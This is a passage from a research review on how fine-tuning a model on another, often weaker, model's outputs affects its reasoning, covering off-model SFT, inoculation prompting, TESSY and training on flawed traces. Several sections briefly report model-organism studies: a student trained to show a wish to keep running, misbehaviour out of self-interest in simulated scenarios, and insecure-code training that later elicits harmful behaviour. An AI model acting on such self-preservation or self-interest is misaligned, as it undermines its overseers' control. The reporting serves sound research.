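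Many of these results appear as heatmaps, coloured grids with one cell for each student-teacher pair. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small difference in one cell means little, and the pattern across the grid is better evidence.

### Weak teachers, surprising text and noise

A student that imitates a less able teacher should get worse, and this could happen even if it never sees the teacher attempt any mathematics. Chat answers partly reflect their writer's ability, so the student might predict them better by acting less capable in general.

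Qwen students also lost accuracy after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were stronger than they were, so weak teachers can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the students' accuracy losses against the performance gap between student and teacher. The line predicted a substantial loss even when the two performed equally well, and it reached zero loss at a gap of −0.13. If the gap is the student's score minus the teacher's, the teacher had to score 13 percentage points higher for the line to predict no loss.

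Teacher quality probably still matters. Most of the correlation comes from the Llama models, which were bad at mathematics and tended to harm the students that learned from them. Without the Llama models, the correlation fell to 0.389, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation in losses. Some of that drop may come from removing the weakest models, since a narrower range of ability tends to weaken a correlation.

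The researchers also considered whether surprising text does the harm, because fitting it might push the model's weights in erratic directions. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens)

If a student gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity correlated only weakly with the losses. Training students on teacher-generated lists of three-digit numbers did much less damage than training them on chat answers, even though the lists had higher perplexity.

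Surprise, meaning how improbable the student model finds the training text, appears more important in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026). The experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B to show either concern for animal welfare or a wish to keep running. GPT-4.1 drafted the training answers, and one of four models then rewrote them. Before this training, the student scored between 0.73 and 0.74 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It scored between 0.57 and 0.60 after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, and between 0.67 and 0.69 after training on its own rewrites or those of a larger Qwen model. Scores fell more when the student assigned lower probability to the rewritten texts.

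That result also fits the style explanation, since the student assigns low probability to prose in an unfamiliar style. A remedy in the paper fits it as well. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.70 to 0.48 on GPQA after LoRA training on answers from Claude Opus, but scored 0.63 when the training loss ignored the 5% of tokens to which Qwen assigned the lowest probability. Those tokens may be where Opus's style differs most from Qwen's. The number lists distinguish the two explanations better, because they are improbable but contain no reasoning for the student to copy.

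Finally, the researchers tested whether training on another model's text acts like random noise in the weights, which would lower the student's accuracy whatever the prompt. They trained students on an equal mix of the students' own answers and a teacher's, with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's request) that named "mode A" for the students' own answers and "mode B" for the teacher's. The students lost accuracy in mode B but not in mode A. Because the same weights produced both results, training had not destroyed the ability to reason.

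Qwen students showed the same separation after full fine-tuning, but Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes. The researchers suggest that it had trouble distinguishing Llama-8B's answers from its own, but they add that this doesn't explain why the problem arose only with full fine-tuning.

### Restoring the student's own style

If a student has only changed how it reasons, a little training on its old style should restore its scores. The researchers took students trained on Llama-8B's answers and briefly trained them on their own chat answers, written before the Llama-8B training. These answers were unrelated to the test problems, yet the students usually regained their original accuracy quickly. With full fine-tuning, Qwen again recovered completely, but Llama-70B did not.

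The researchers consider this their best evidence, because a few chat answers can't teach a model to solve olympiad problems. It shows that the damage was shallow, but not that style caused it. The student's own answers would also undo any other change, including a change in how much it writes before giving a result. A student that had learned brevity from a chat teacher would lose most on problems that need long working, which is where the losses appeared. Comparing answers of similar length before and after training would help separate brevity from other habits.

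In another test, the researchers gave a Qwen student trained on Llama's answers the opening of a solution by the original Qwen, a technique called prefilling, and the student's accuracy improved. Some of this improvement must come from the steps already in the opening, so they also gave Qwen's openings to Llama models. The Llama models improved more slowly as the openings got longer. This suggests that the opening also helped the Qwen student return to its old style, although the Llama models are weaker and may just be worse at finishing another model's solution.

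The researchers also measured pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose training lowers a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 40% to 20%. The gap is 20 points with one attempt, but with 64 attempts both versions of the model are almost certain to succeed at least once. On Olympiads, the gap between Qwen-30B before and after training on Llama's answers narrowed as the number of attempts rose to 64. So on many problems the trained model had become less reliable but could still solve them. The gap didn't close completely, so on some problems its chance of success may have fallen close to zero.

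Reinforcement learning was a less dependable remedy. The researchers trained damaged students with rewards on Olympiads and tested them on APPS, a set of programming problems. This often restored some performance, but not consistently, and they suspect better settings would have recovered more. Rewarding correct answers should usually recover a lost ability that is easy to reach, so these mixed results are some evidence that the damage is not always shallow.

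### Training only on final outputs

A student might keep its reasoning style if training does not include its reasoning. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B can either answer directly or write a reasoning trace first. The researchers turned reasoning off while training these models on a teacher's answers, then turned it on for the tests. These students lost less accuracy, as the style explanation predicts.

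Despite this result, training on final answers can still harm a model. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5% after ordinary SFT on answers without reasoning traces. Its outputs also became much shorter, because the training favoured short responses over long reasoning.

The difference may come from the mode in which the student trains. A student that trains with reasoning turned off has a separate reasoning mode to return to, as students in the system-prompt experiment could return to mode A. But if it trains on answers without reasoning in the mode where it normally reasons, it can learn to stop reasoning. Removing the reasoning from a weak supervisor's demonstrations can therefore teach the student not to reason, rather than to reason in a bad style.

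### Asking for the unwanted style during training

The last test of the style explanation used inoculation prompting, which tries to keep a model from learning a habit by asking for that habit during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model kept both habits when it answered unrelated requests.

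The researchers then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the tests. The model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they trained it with an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The Spanish prompt also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals, though this didn't happen with a Qwen model.

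The size of the SFT gradient suggests why the method works. For a token with probability p, the gradient has size 1 − p. If the model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 0.01, the gradient is 0.99. If the prompt has already raised that probability to 0.95, the gradient is only 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish under every prompt. The prompt doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

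Tan and colleagues propose much the same explanation. They support it with the finding that the prompt had to describe the unwanted behaviour, while a placebo with similar wording had no effect. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the instructions that best elicit a behaviour before training also tend to best prevent the model from learning it.

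A model's reasoning style is harder to name than a trait like writing in Spanish, so the forum researchers used examples. While training the student on Llama-8B's answers, they put ten other chat requests and Llama-8B's answers to them in the system prompt, or presented such exchanges as earlier turns of the conversation. As a control, they used ten answers from Qwen-30B. They removed all of these examples for the tests.

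Showing the models examples of Llama's style reduced the losses for Qwen-235B and DeepSeek, but was less effective for Qwen-4B and Llama-70B. The control never helped, so the benefit didn't come from the longer prompt. The smallest Qwen student may not have imitated Llama strongly enough from ten examples, in which case the training texts would have remained surprising to it.

The style explanation fits Llama-70B less well. Its teacher, Llama-8B, is from the same family, so the teacher's style should be fairly familiar, and in the GPQA experiments a larger model from the student's own family did little harm. Yet Llama-70B lost accuracy in both modes under full fine-tuning, recovered only partly, and gained little from inoculation. Because its teacher was much weaker, imitation of a weak teacher may explain its losses better than an unfamiliar style does.

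An inoculated habit may also return. In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, models trained on insecure code behaved normally without a special prompt, but the system prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out harmful behaviour on other topics. A student inoculated against its supervisor's style might likewise fall back into it when a user's prompt resembled the training examples.

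### A pirate voice without a loss of ability

The forum study includes a control that the pirate experiments of Somerstep and colleagues lacked. However, it tested mathematics instead of the content of the pirate answers. The researchers told each student to talk like a pirate, collected its answers, and trained the student on those answers without the instruction. The students lost little or no accuracy, except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate speech.

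A large change in vocabulary and tone is therefore not enough to damage reasoning. The student's own pirate answers presumably kept its usual order of steps and its usual checks, while another model's answers would differ in these too. This narrows the style explanation to such habits, which are much harder to count than greetings or bold type. The researchers inferred the role of these habits from changes in accuracy. Counting the checks or measuring the length of each step before and after training would test this more directly.

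The pirate result also bears on a rival account from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*. They found that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(p_trained / p_original), over answers from the trained model

Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it. But a model that answers ordinary requests as a pirate should also be far from the original, which would almost never write such answers. If distance alone caused the damage, the pirate students should have lost accuracy too. Measuring KL for them and for the students trained on Llama's answers would show whether the two accounts conflict.

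### Keeping the student's text in the training data

The forum researchers suggested mixing the student's own answers into the training data, and de la Fuente and Conmy tested this with Qwen3-32B. Claude Opus had written 9,963 answers from the point of view of a philosophy of impermanence. These answers were meant to make Qwen less likely to misbehave out of self-interest in simulated scenarios. The mixed dataset added 2,956 answers that Qwen had written to general prompts.

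| Training | GPQA score | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Opus answers | 0.48 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Opus answers mixed with Qwen's | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Opus answers first, Qwen's afterwards | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of text from the start preserved both the GPQA score and the new behaviour. Training on Qwen's answers afterwards restored the GPQA score but removed almost all of what Opus had taught. This is a problem for the quick recovery in the forum study, where the students had nothing useful to lose from Llama's chat answers. A developer who wanted to keep a weak supervisor's lessons might erase them by restoring the student's style at the end. (The figures come from several runs, so small differences in the table mean little.)

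The benefit depended on which model wrote the added answers. In a single run with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same general prompts, the student scored 38.9% on GPQA, compared with 71.7% with Qwen's. Many of the lost points came from questions it never finished answering. It gave a readable final answer to only 52.5% of questions with Sonnet's text, compared with 99% with its own. In related runs, however, damaged students were also less accurate on the questions they did finish.

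These losses don't appear on every test. In the animal welfare experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy found no clear difference on MMLU between training on the student's own rewrites and training on another model's. On MATH, both kinds of training lowered scores by a similar amount, which doesn't match the losses on mathematics in the forum study. The two studies used different students, training texts and selections of problems, so comparing them doesn't show which habits matter for which kind of question.

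A more elaborate approach lets the student write only the connecting phrases in a reasoning trace. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, used GPT-OSS-120B to teach programming to Qwen3-8B. Their method, TESSY, builds each trace in turns:

1. The student begins, usually with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see".
2. A small classifier finds where the student moves from style to problem-solving and removes everything after that point.
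3. The teacher continues with the problem-solving, and a second classifier cuts its text off where style begins again.
4. The models alternate in stretches of up to 20 tokens, and the student writes the final answer.

The researchers compared this with other ways of dividing the work, using two programming tests:

| Text used to train Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 18.8 |
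| Teacher writes everything | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Teacher writes the reasoning, student the answer | 47.9 | 12.5 |
| Student writes the reasoning, teacher the answer | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| Student writes everything after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 25.4 |

TESSY is best compared with the row where the teacher wrote all the reasoning, because the student wrote the final answer in both cases. Letting the student also write the connecting phrases raised the score on LiveCodeBench-V5 from 47.9 to 62.9. This is strong evidence that form affects what a student can learn from correct reasoning, though the teacher's next steps may also have changed when it had to continue from the student's words.

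Familiar style isn't enough by itself, since the student got worse even when it wrote all of the text. It had to write reasoning for an answer it had already seen, which may have made the reasoning less natural. On LiveCodeBench-V5, the lowest score came from texts in which the teacher wrote only the final answer. Perhaps the teacher's program often didn't follow from the student's reasoning, so the student learned to ignore its own reasoning.

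Others have nevertheless had success with reasoning that the student writes for a known answer. *Weasel* (2026) reports that training web agents on another source's reasoning sometimes made them perform worse than before, so the researchers kept the expert's actions and had the student write a reason for each one. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) found that results depended on which teacher had written the reasoning traces, so the developers regenerated some of them to match their model's own reasoning. The refinement method of Somerstep and colleagues also keeps the student's own writing.

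In the forum researchers' trials, DPO on another model's answers avoided the loss of ability. But it also failed to teach a student to talk like a pirate, even though all of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones were in pirate speech. When the researchers changed the settings to make the student learn the voice, it sometimes produced only repeated symbols.

The size of these losses depends on the training settings. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the harm that specialised fine-tuning does to general ability. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance on other kinds of task can fall early in training on long reasoning traces and then recover and improve, so a decline seen after a short run could be temporary. But the models in TESSY's comparisons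 were trained for up to nine passes through the data, and the students of the stronger teacher still did worse than before, so longer training doesn't always solve the problem.

The same study found that stronger students learned useful procedures, such as going back to correct a mistake, while weaker students imitated only the length of the traces. A strong student may therefore be better at picking out what is useful in a weak supervisor's reasoning. But most of the remedies in this section come from experiments with stronger teachers, and they could help less when the supervisor's problem-solving steps are poor.

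### Answers without commas

A model can also lose content when an instruction only prevents it from writing in its usual form. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models 40 questions with and without small restrictions, such as a ban on commas. In their opening example, the ban cut a response by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 685 tokens to 297 and turned a structured explanation into a passage of plain prose. Across all the questions, the ban made this model's answers 27% less comprehensive, according to an LLM judge that compared the two versions.

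Other restrictions, including a ban on the word "the", had similar effects. Averaged over eight restrictions, the seven models lost between 17% and 48% of their comprehensiveness score, as judged by GPT-4o. Ten human evaluators who didn't know which answer was restricted also found large losses, which were greater for information than for readability and conciseness.

The models could usually still give a full answer without commas. When Llama answered freely first and then rewrote its answer without commas, its responses returned to full length, compared with 51% of that length when the ban applied from the start. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's responses rose only from 9% to 40% of full length, so the model may have had trouble with comma-free writing itself. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the shortening a planning failure, because the model chooses a shorter kind of answer as soon as it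 reads the restriction.

They trace this fragility to instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Under the same restrictions, base models showed only small and inconsistent changes. Qwen's base model improved by 7%, while its chat version lost 48%. However, the base model's score had less room to fall, since its unrestricted answers scored 5.8 out of 10, compared with about 9 for the chat version.

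Openings seem especially important. When the researchers told Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct only to leave out conversational openers such as "Certainly!", its answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and became 40% less comprehensive. The opener may act as a cue for the long, organised answer that usually follows it. SFT easily changes openings, so a student that adopts a weak supervisor's opening might also stop producing the fuller answer that followed its old one. A simpler possibility is that the model took the instruction as a request to be brief.

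The experiment shows that a strong answer can depend on features that seem irrelevant to its content. It involved no training and no second model, so it can't show that copied style causes the losses in off-model SFT. The drop in quality from restricting Llama's answers was also easy to miss. When a judge scored the answers one at a time, quality appeared to fall by only 3.5%, but the fall was 23.4% when the same judge saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side. Researchers should therefore compare a student's answers directly with those of the untouched student to find out what it has lost by copying its supervisor.

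## When the copied form helps

If the quality of an answer depends partly on its form, a strong model could improve by copying a better form from a weak one. A large model that skips steps in mathematics problems might solve more of them after imitating a small model that writes out every step, even if the small model makes more mistakes. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, published at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026.

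### Solutions from smaller teachers

The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The students were larger Qwen2.5 models without this training. Each teacher wrote one solution to each of the harder training problems in MATH, and the students learned from the complete solutions, including the reasoning, by ordinary SFT. They trained on all of a teacher's solutions in one version of the experiment and only on those with the correct final answer in another.

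These are the results for the smallest student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 500 test problems from MATH:

| Training | MATH score | Reasoning gap recovered | Same gap, counted from the untouched student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | n/a | 0% |
| All traces from the 0.5B teacher | 52.0 | 41% | −41% |
| Correct traces from the 0.5B teacher | 69.2 | 77% | 45% |
| All traces from the 1.5B teacher | 71.2 | 58% | 55% |
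| Correct traces from the 1.5B teacher | 79.0 | 94% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on the student itself | 80.2 | 100% | 100% |

The third column is a measure that Yuan and colleagues call reasoning gap recovered, or RGR:

RGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student after reinforcement learning − weak teacher)

RGR works like PGR, except that the ceiling is the student's score after reinforcement learning instead of after training on correct answers. The 0.5B teacher scored 32.2 on MATH, so its student's RGR was (52.0 − 32.2) / (80.2 − 32.2) = 41%, even though the training had made the student worse. Without any training, the student would have had an RGR of 58%. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, uses the student's score before training in place of the teacher's. Measured this way, training on all of the 0.5B teacher's traces moved the student 41% of the gap in the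 wrong direction, while the figure for the 1.5B teacher's correct traces is still 94%.

Training on the 0.5B teacher's traces raised the student's score on Minerva, a set of undergraduate questions in science and mathematics, from 13.6 to 26.8. Minerva was the student's worst mathematics test before training, so even a poor teacher's way of working may have been an improvement there. The student's score fell on other tests, including OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, where it went from 25.6 to 16.3, and the AMC, a school competition with 40 questions, where it went from 40 to 35.

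"Weak" in this study mostly means small. Two of the teachers scored much higher on MATH than their students did before training. The 7B teacher scored 77.8 to its 14B student's 62.2, and the 14B teacher scored 80.6 to its 32B student's 60.4. Those two cases resemble ordinary teaching by a more able model, so the pairs with a less accurate teacher provide better evidence about weak supervision. The 1.5B teacher scored 59.0, just below the 7B student's 60.2. Training on all of the 1.5B teacher's traces raised the 14B student from 62.2 to 70.2, and training on only the correct ones raised it to 76.0.

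The experiment also relied on knowing the correct answers, both to reward the teachers for solving MATH problems during reinforcement learning and to select the correct traces. A developer whose supervisor is weak because nobody knows the answers could not train the teachers or select traces this way.

### What the student copied

One printed example shows how the 1.5B teacher's traces could help. The task was to find the last digit of the number of ways to build a certain kind of chain of sets. The untouched student reasoned briefly, chose a wrong formula, wrote a Python program to evaluate it and then made up the program's output, since it couldn't run code. The teacher found the right formula, a sum of ten powers, and worked out the last digit of each. It gave the last digit of 5¹⁰ as 0 instead of 5, so its final answer was wrong. The trained student used the teacher's layout and method,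 avoided the mistake and got the right answer. The untouched student's solution had 307 tokens, the teacher's had 1,038 and the trained student's had 984.

In this case, the student copied its teacher's form and did the arithmetic with its own ability. It also stopped inventing program output, which may explain much of the overall improvement. A model with that habit loses points for reasons unrelated to its mathematical knowledge, and almost any demonstration of working by hand might fix it.

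Responses became longer for all three students. On the AMC questions, the average lengths (apparently in tokens) were:

| Student | Untouched | After training on the 1.5B teacher's traces | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 883 | 1,546 | 1,122 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 644 | 1,559 | 1,003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 600 | 1,374 | 1,121 |

The paper doesn't give the teacher's average length on these questions, so we can't calculate how far the students moved towards it. But the students wrote 23% to 55% more than the same models did after reinforcement learning, and the extra length doesn't seem to have helped. Trained on all of the 1.5B teacher's traces, the 7B student scored 52.5 on the AMC and the 14B student 47.5. The same models scored 57.5 and 60.0 with reinforcement learning instead, and their answers were shorter. The students probably copied some of their teacher's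 wordiness along with its useful steps.

To find out whether a teacher's size or its way of reasoning mattered more, Yuan and colleagues also used teachers trained without reinforcement learning. The 7B student scored 71.2 on MATH after learning from the 1.5B reasoning model and 67.2 after learning from a 32B model that had not been trained to reason. On the AMC, the 32B model itself scored 42.5 and the 1.5B model 27.5. But the student scored 52.5 after learning from the 1.5B model and only about 40 after learning from the 32B model, no better than before training. The smallest reasoning model was a better teacher than the largest non-reasoning one in most comparisons, and using larger non-reasoning teachers brought no meaningful improvement.

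Accuracy could also explain these results. The 1.5B teacher's reinforcement learning used MATH training problems, which may have included the ones it later solved for the students. Its traces could have been correct more often than its test scores suggest. The 32B model had no such training. Comparing the teachers on equal numbers of correct traces would separate the effect of form from that of accuracy.

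### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

Students also improved when every trace they trained on had a wrong final answer. The 7B student trained only on the 1.5B teacher's wrong traces scored 70.2 on MATH, 10 points above its starting level. Its average over five tests rose from 30.7 to 43.8, compared with 45.6 after training on all traces and 50.8 after training on only the correct ones. Yuan and colleagues write that the wrong traces did better than the full set here, but the wrong traces score slightly lower in their table. The 14B and 32B students, whose wrong traces came from larger teachers, gained 14 and 17 points on average. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many traces each set contained, and wrong traces would tend to come from harder problems, so the sets differed in more than correctness.

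Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, controlled the traces more closely. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, was the same size but stronger at mathematics, with 90.4 on MATH against the student's 84.8. The team started with 4,618 correct traces and damaged them in different ways, then trained a separate copy of the student on each version. For the wrong-answer test, they used a similar number of traces that had failed on their own. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

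| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
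| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

The student trained on traces with wrong answers scored only 3.2 points lower than the student trained on correct ones, and even that small difference is uncertain. Most of it comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The first student solved 9 of them and the second solved 12.

The student tolerates 70% corruption with random digits and then collapses, which makes sense if it learns probabilities and mostly writes the most likely digit. When 70% of digits are random, the right one still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each of the other nine has a probability of 0.07. The student can filter out this noise as it filters out random label errors. When all digits are random, each has a probability of 0.1, so the right one no longer stands out and the student learns to write random numbers in well-organised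 solutions.

Shuffling the steps removed all the improvement, but the students still copied the style of the traces. More than 92% of their responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". When the team deleted two thirds of the steps, the student used words such as "Wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its average score fell from 56.7 to 53.5.

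These students had copied a careful reasoner's phrases without doing the checking. By contrast, removing every sentence that contained such a phrase preserved most of the benefit. The helpful part of a trace therefore seems to be how its steps build on, test and correct earlier ones.

Li and colleagues call this the structure of the trace, and they claim in their preprint's subtitle that structure, "not content", is what matters. This goes too far, because shuffling the steps also damages the content. A step that uses a result from three steps later is no longer valid reasoning, so order is not a surface feature like bold type. The subtitle is gone from the published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. In its abstract, they still call structure critical, but claim only that training on disordered traces brings smaller gains or does harm.

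### Flawed model solutions and correct human ones

A correct demonstration can also be less useful than a flawed one in a more suitable form. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared three kinds of training solution: correct ones written by people, model-written ones with correct final answers, and model-written ones with wrong final answers. The model was Gemma-2-27B-IT, which was larger than all the students and more capable than most of them at these tasks. These are the students' test scores in per cent:

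| Student and test | Human, correct | Model, wrong | Model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 16.2 | 18.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 56 | 53 | 52 |

MBPP contains short programming tasks. The first row averages five training runs, which varied by less than a point, so the advantage of the wrong solutions there is small but probably real. All the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the test itself, so they are somewhat too high.

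Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text from a model is closer than human text to what another model would write, so it is easier for the student to learn from. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 per token on the human solutions and about 0.58 on the model-written ones. The second explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer may contain mostly good steps. The team read ten wrong solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten solutions with correct answers and found faulty reasoning in four.

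To test the first explanation, the team had the large Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their logic. On MATH, this raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma student's from 30% to 37%, higher than any other training set did. Rewording alone therefore appears to have improved correct demonstrations, though some of the gain could come from giving answers in the expected format. In the printed example, the paraphrase ends by stating the final answer in the form the test prompt asks for, and the human solution doesn't.

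Familiarity alone did not make wrong solutions useful. Gemma-2-2B reached only 15% after training on its own wrong solutions, compared with 17% after training on correct human ones. The larger model's wrong solutions probably contained better steps than Gemma-2-2B's. A weak supervisor's errors may be more like the small model's, so this study gives little reason to prefer a weak model's wrong solutions to correct human ones.

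### How many errors a student tolerates

Chandra and colleagues also measured what happens when good form carries no valid reasoning. They asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for solutions in which every step used an invented formula. One of these solves a problem about lemonade by multiplying the number of lemons per gallon by the square root of the number of lemons. The team mixed such solutions with ones that had correct answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures:

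| Share of fully flawed solutions | MATH score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The student's initial loss was about the same on all the mixtures, between 0.55 and 0.59, so the flawed solutions were just as familiar in form as the correct ones. Accuracy still fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions rose. Before training, the student scored 12% when given only the problem and 17% when its prompt included four solved examples. Training stopped improving on the 12% baseline when three quarters of the solutions were flawed, and on the 17% baseline when roughly 30% were.

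In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, removing wrong traces helped more when the teacher was weaker. It raised the MATH score by 17.2 points for the student of the 0.5B teacher, 7.8 for the 7B student of the 1.5B teacher, and 0.2 for the 32B student of the 14B teacher. A less accurate teacher makes more mistakes, and its mistakes are probably worse. If the 0.5B model did about as well on the training problems as on the test, two thirds of its traces were wrong, and many may have been more like the lemonade solution than a single arithmetic slip.

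Filtering can also remove good examples. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all of the about 1,000 traces scored 50.0 on the AIME 2025 competition, while one trained on only the 421 with correct answers scored 43.3. On another competition, the scores were 53.3 and 33.3. The filter had removed most of the long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, but it had also cut the training set by more than half, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects. A fair test would compare this filter with removing the same number of traces at random.

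Checking the individual steps of a weak supervisor's demonstrations would make more sense than checking only the final answers. A demonstration that goes wrong in its last line can still teach a student how to work through a problem, and one that reaches the right answer by luck can contain reasoning the student shouldn't copy. But checking steps takes more effort and expertise, and the weak supervisor may be unable to do it.

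### Students that already reason well

How much a student can gain depends on how well it performed before training. The Qwen2.5-1.5B student in *Shape of Thought* could already solve 53% of the MATH problems, and none of the training sets improved this by more than about three points. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the same model started at 0%, or 9% when shown solved examples. It reached 18% after training on wrong solutions and 34% after training on correct ones. Correctness may have mattered so much because Countdown requires an exact sequence of operations.

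*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tried to isolate the contribution of form by fine-tuning models on long reasoning traces, using only problems the models could already solve. The models still improved substantially at reasoning, though they can't have learned many new facts from such problems. The result suggests that some models have enough knowledge to solve harder problems but don't reliably work through them, so demonstrations of a better procedure can help.

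The same kind of training can also remove a good procedure. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen student on short worked solutions from a public dataset, its MATH score fell from 84.8 to 70.4 and its responses shrank from 684 tokens to 515. Fine-tuning on the long traces raised the score to 89.2 and lengthened the responses to 3,972 tokens. Short solutions can leave out the step of going back to recheck earlier work. One in the paper derives that a number must be both above 1,000 and at most 100. After noting the contradiction, it ignores one of the conditions instead of rechecking them, and answers 100. The correct answer is 901.

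A student that already writes out its reasoning has more to lose from a supervisor that doesn't. Twist, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that ordinary fine-tuning on answers without reasoning traces can quickly stop reasoning models from producing valid traces, while their final answers still look plausible. Even a supervisor that does write out its reasoning could do harm if its style is unfamiliar to the student, as in the experiments with off-model SFT.

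*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small students learned better from short solutions and got much worse after training on even a few long ones. Long solutions should be less of a problem in weak-to-strong training, where the student is the more capable model.

Copying a weak model's form is therefore most likely to help a strong base model that knows a lot of mathematics but has had little training in working through problems, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Many current strong models already plan, check and correct their work, so a small supervisor would have less to teach them. Yuan and colleagues also note that their method needs a weak model that can produce well-structured reasoning, and that such a model may not exist in more complex fields. They tested the method mainly on mathematics, where a reader can follow each step and easily check the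 final answer. Essays and medical advice can't be checked this way, so it may be harder to tell which of a supervisor's habits improve them.

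## Learning from weak outputs without imitating them

If a developer can't tell which of a weak supervisor's habits are worth copying, it may be safer not to train the student to reproduce the supervisor's texts. The student can instead learn from the difference between two weak answers, or from a weak model's criticism of its own answers. The developer can also keep the weak texts as demonstrations and change the loss so that the student doesn't have to match every token.

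### Better and worse answers from weak models

To compare imitation with preference tuning, Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public collection in which many chat models answered the same prompts and GPT-4 scored the answers. They removed all answers from models rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, at 1,091, and the others included Alpaca-7B and the chat versions of Llama 2. One of the models they trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was rated 1,176. Each training pair had a higher-scoring answer and a lower-scoring one.

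One copy of the student trained on the better answers with SFT, and another trained on the pairs with DPO:

| Test | Untouched | SFT on better answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| MATH | 43.0 | 34.6 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, LLM judge) | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.2 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
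| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 72.7 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 55.1 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Average | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO raised the student's score only slightly, but SFT on the same preferred answers lowered it by almost eight points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern. SFT lowered its score from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it from 57.8 to 59.0.

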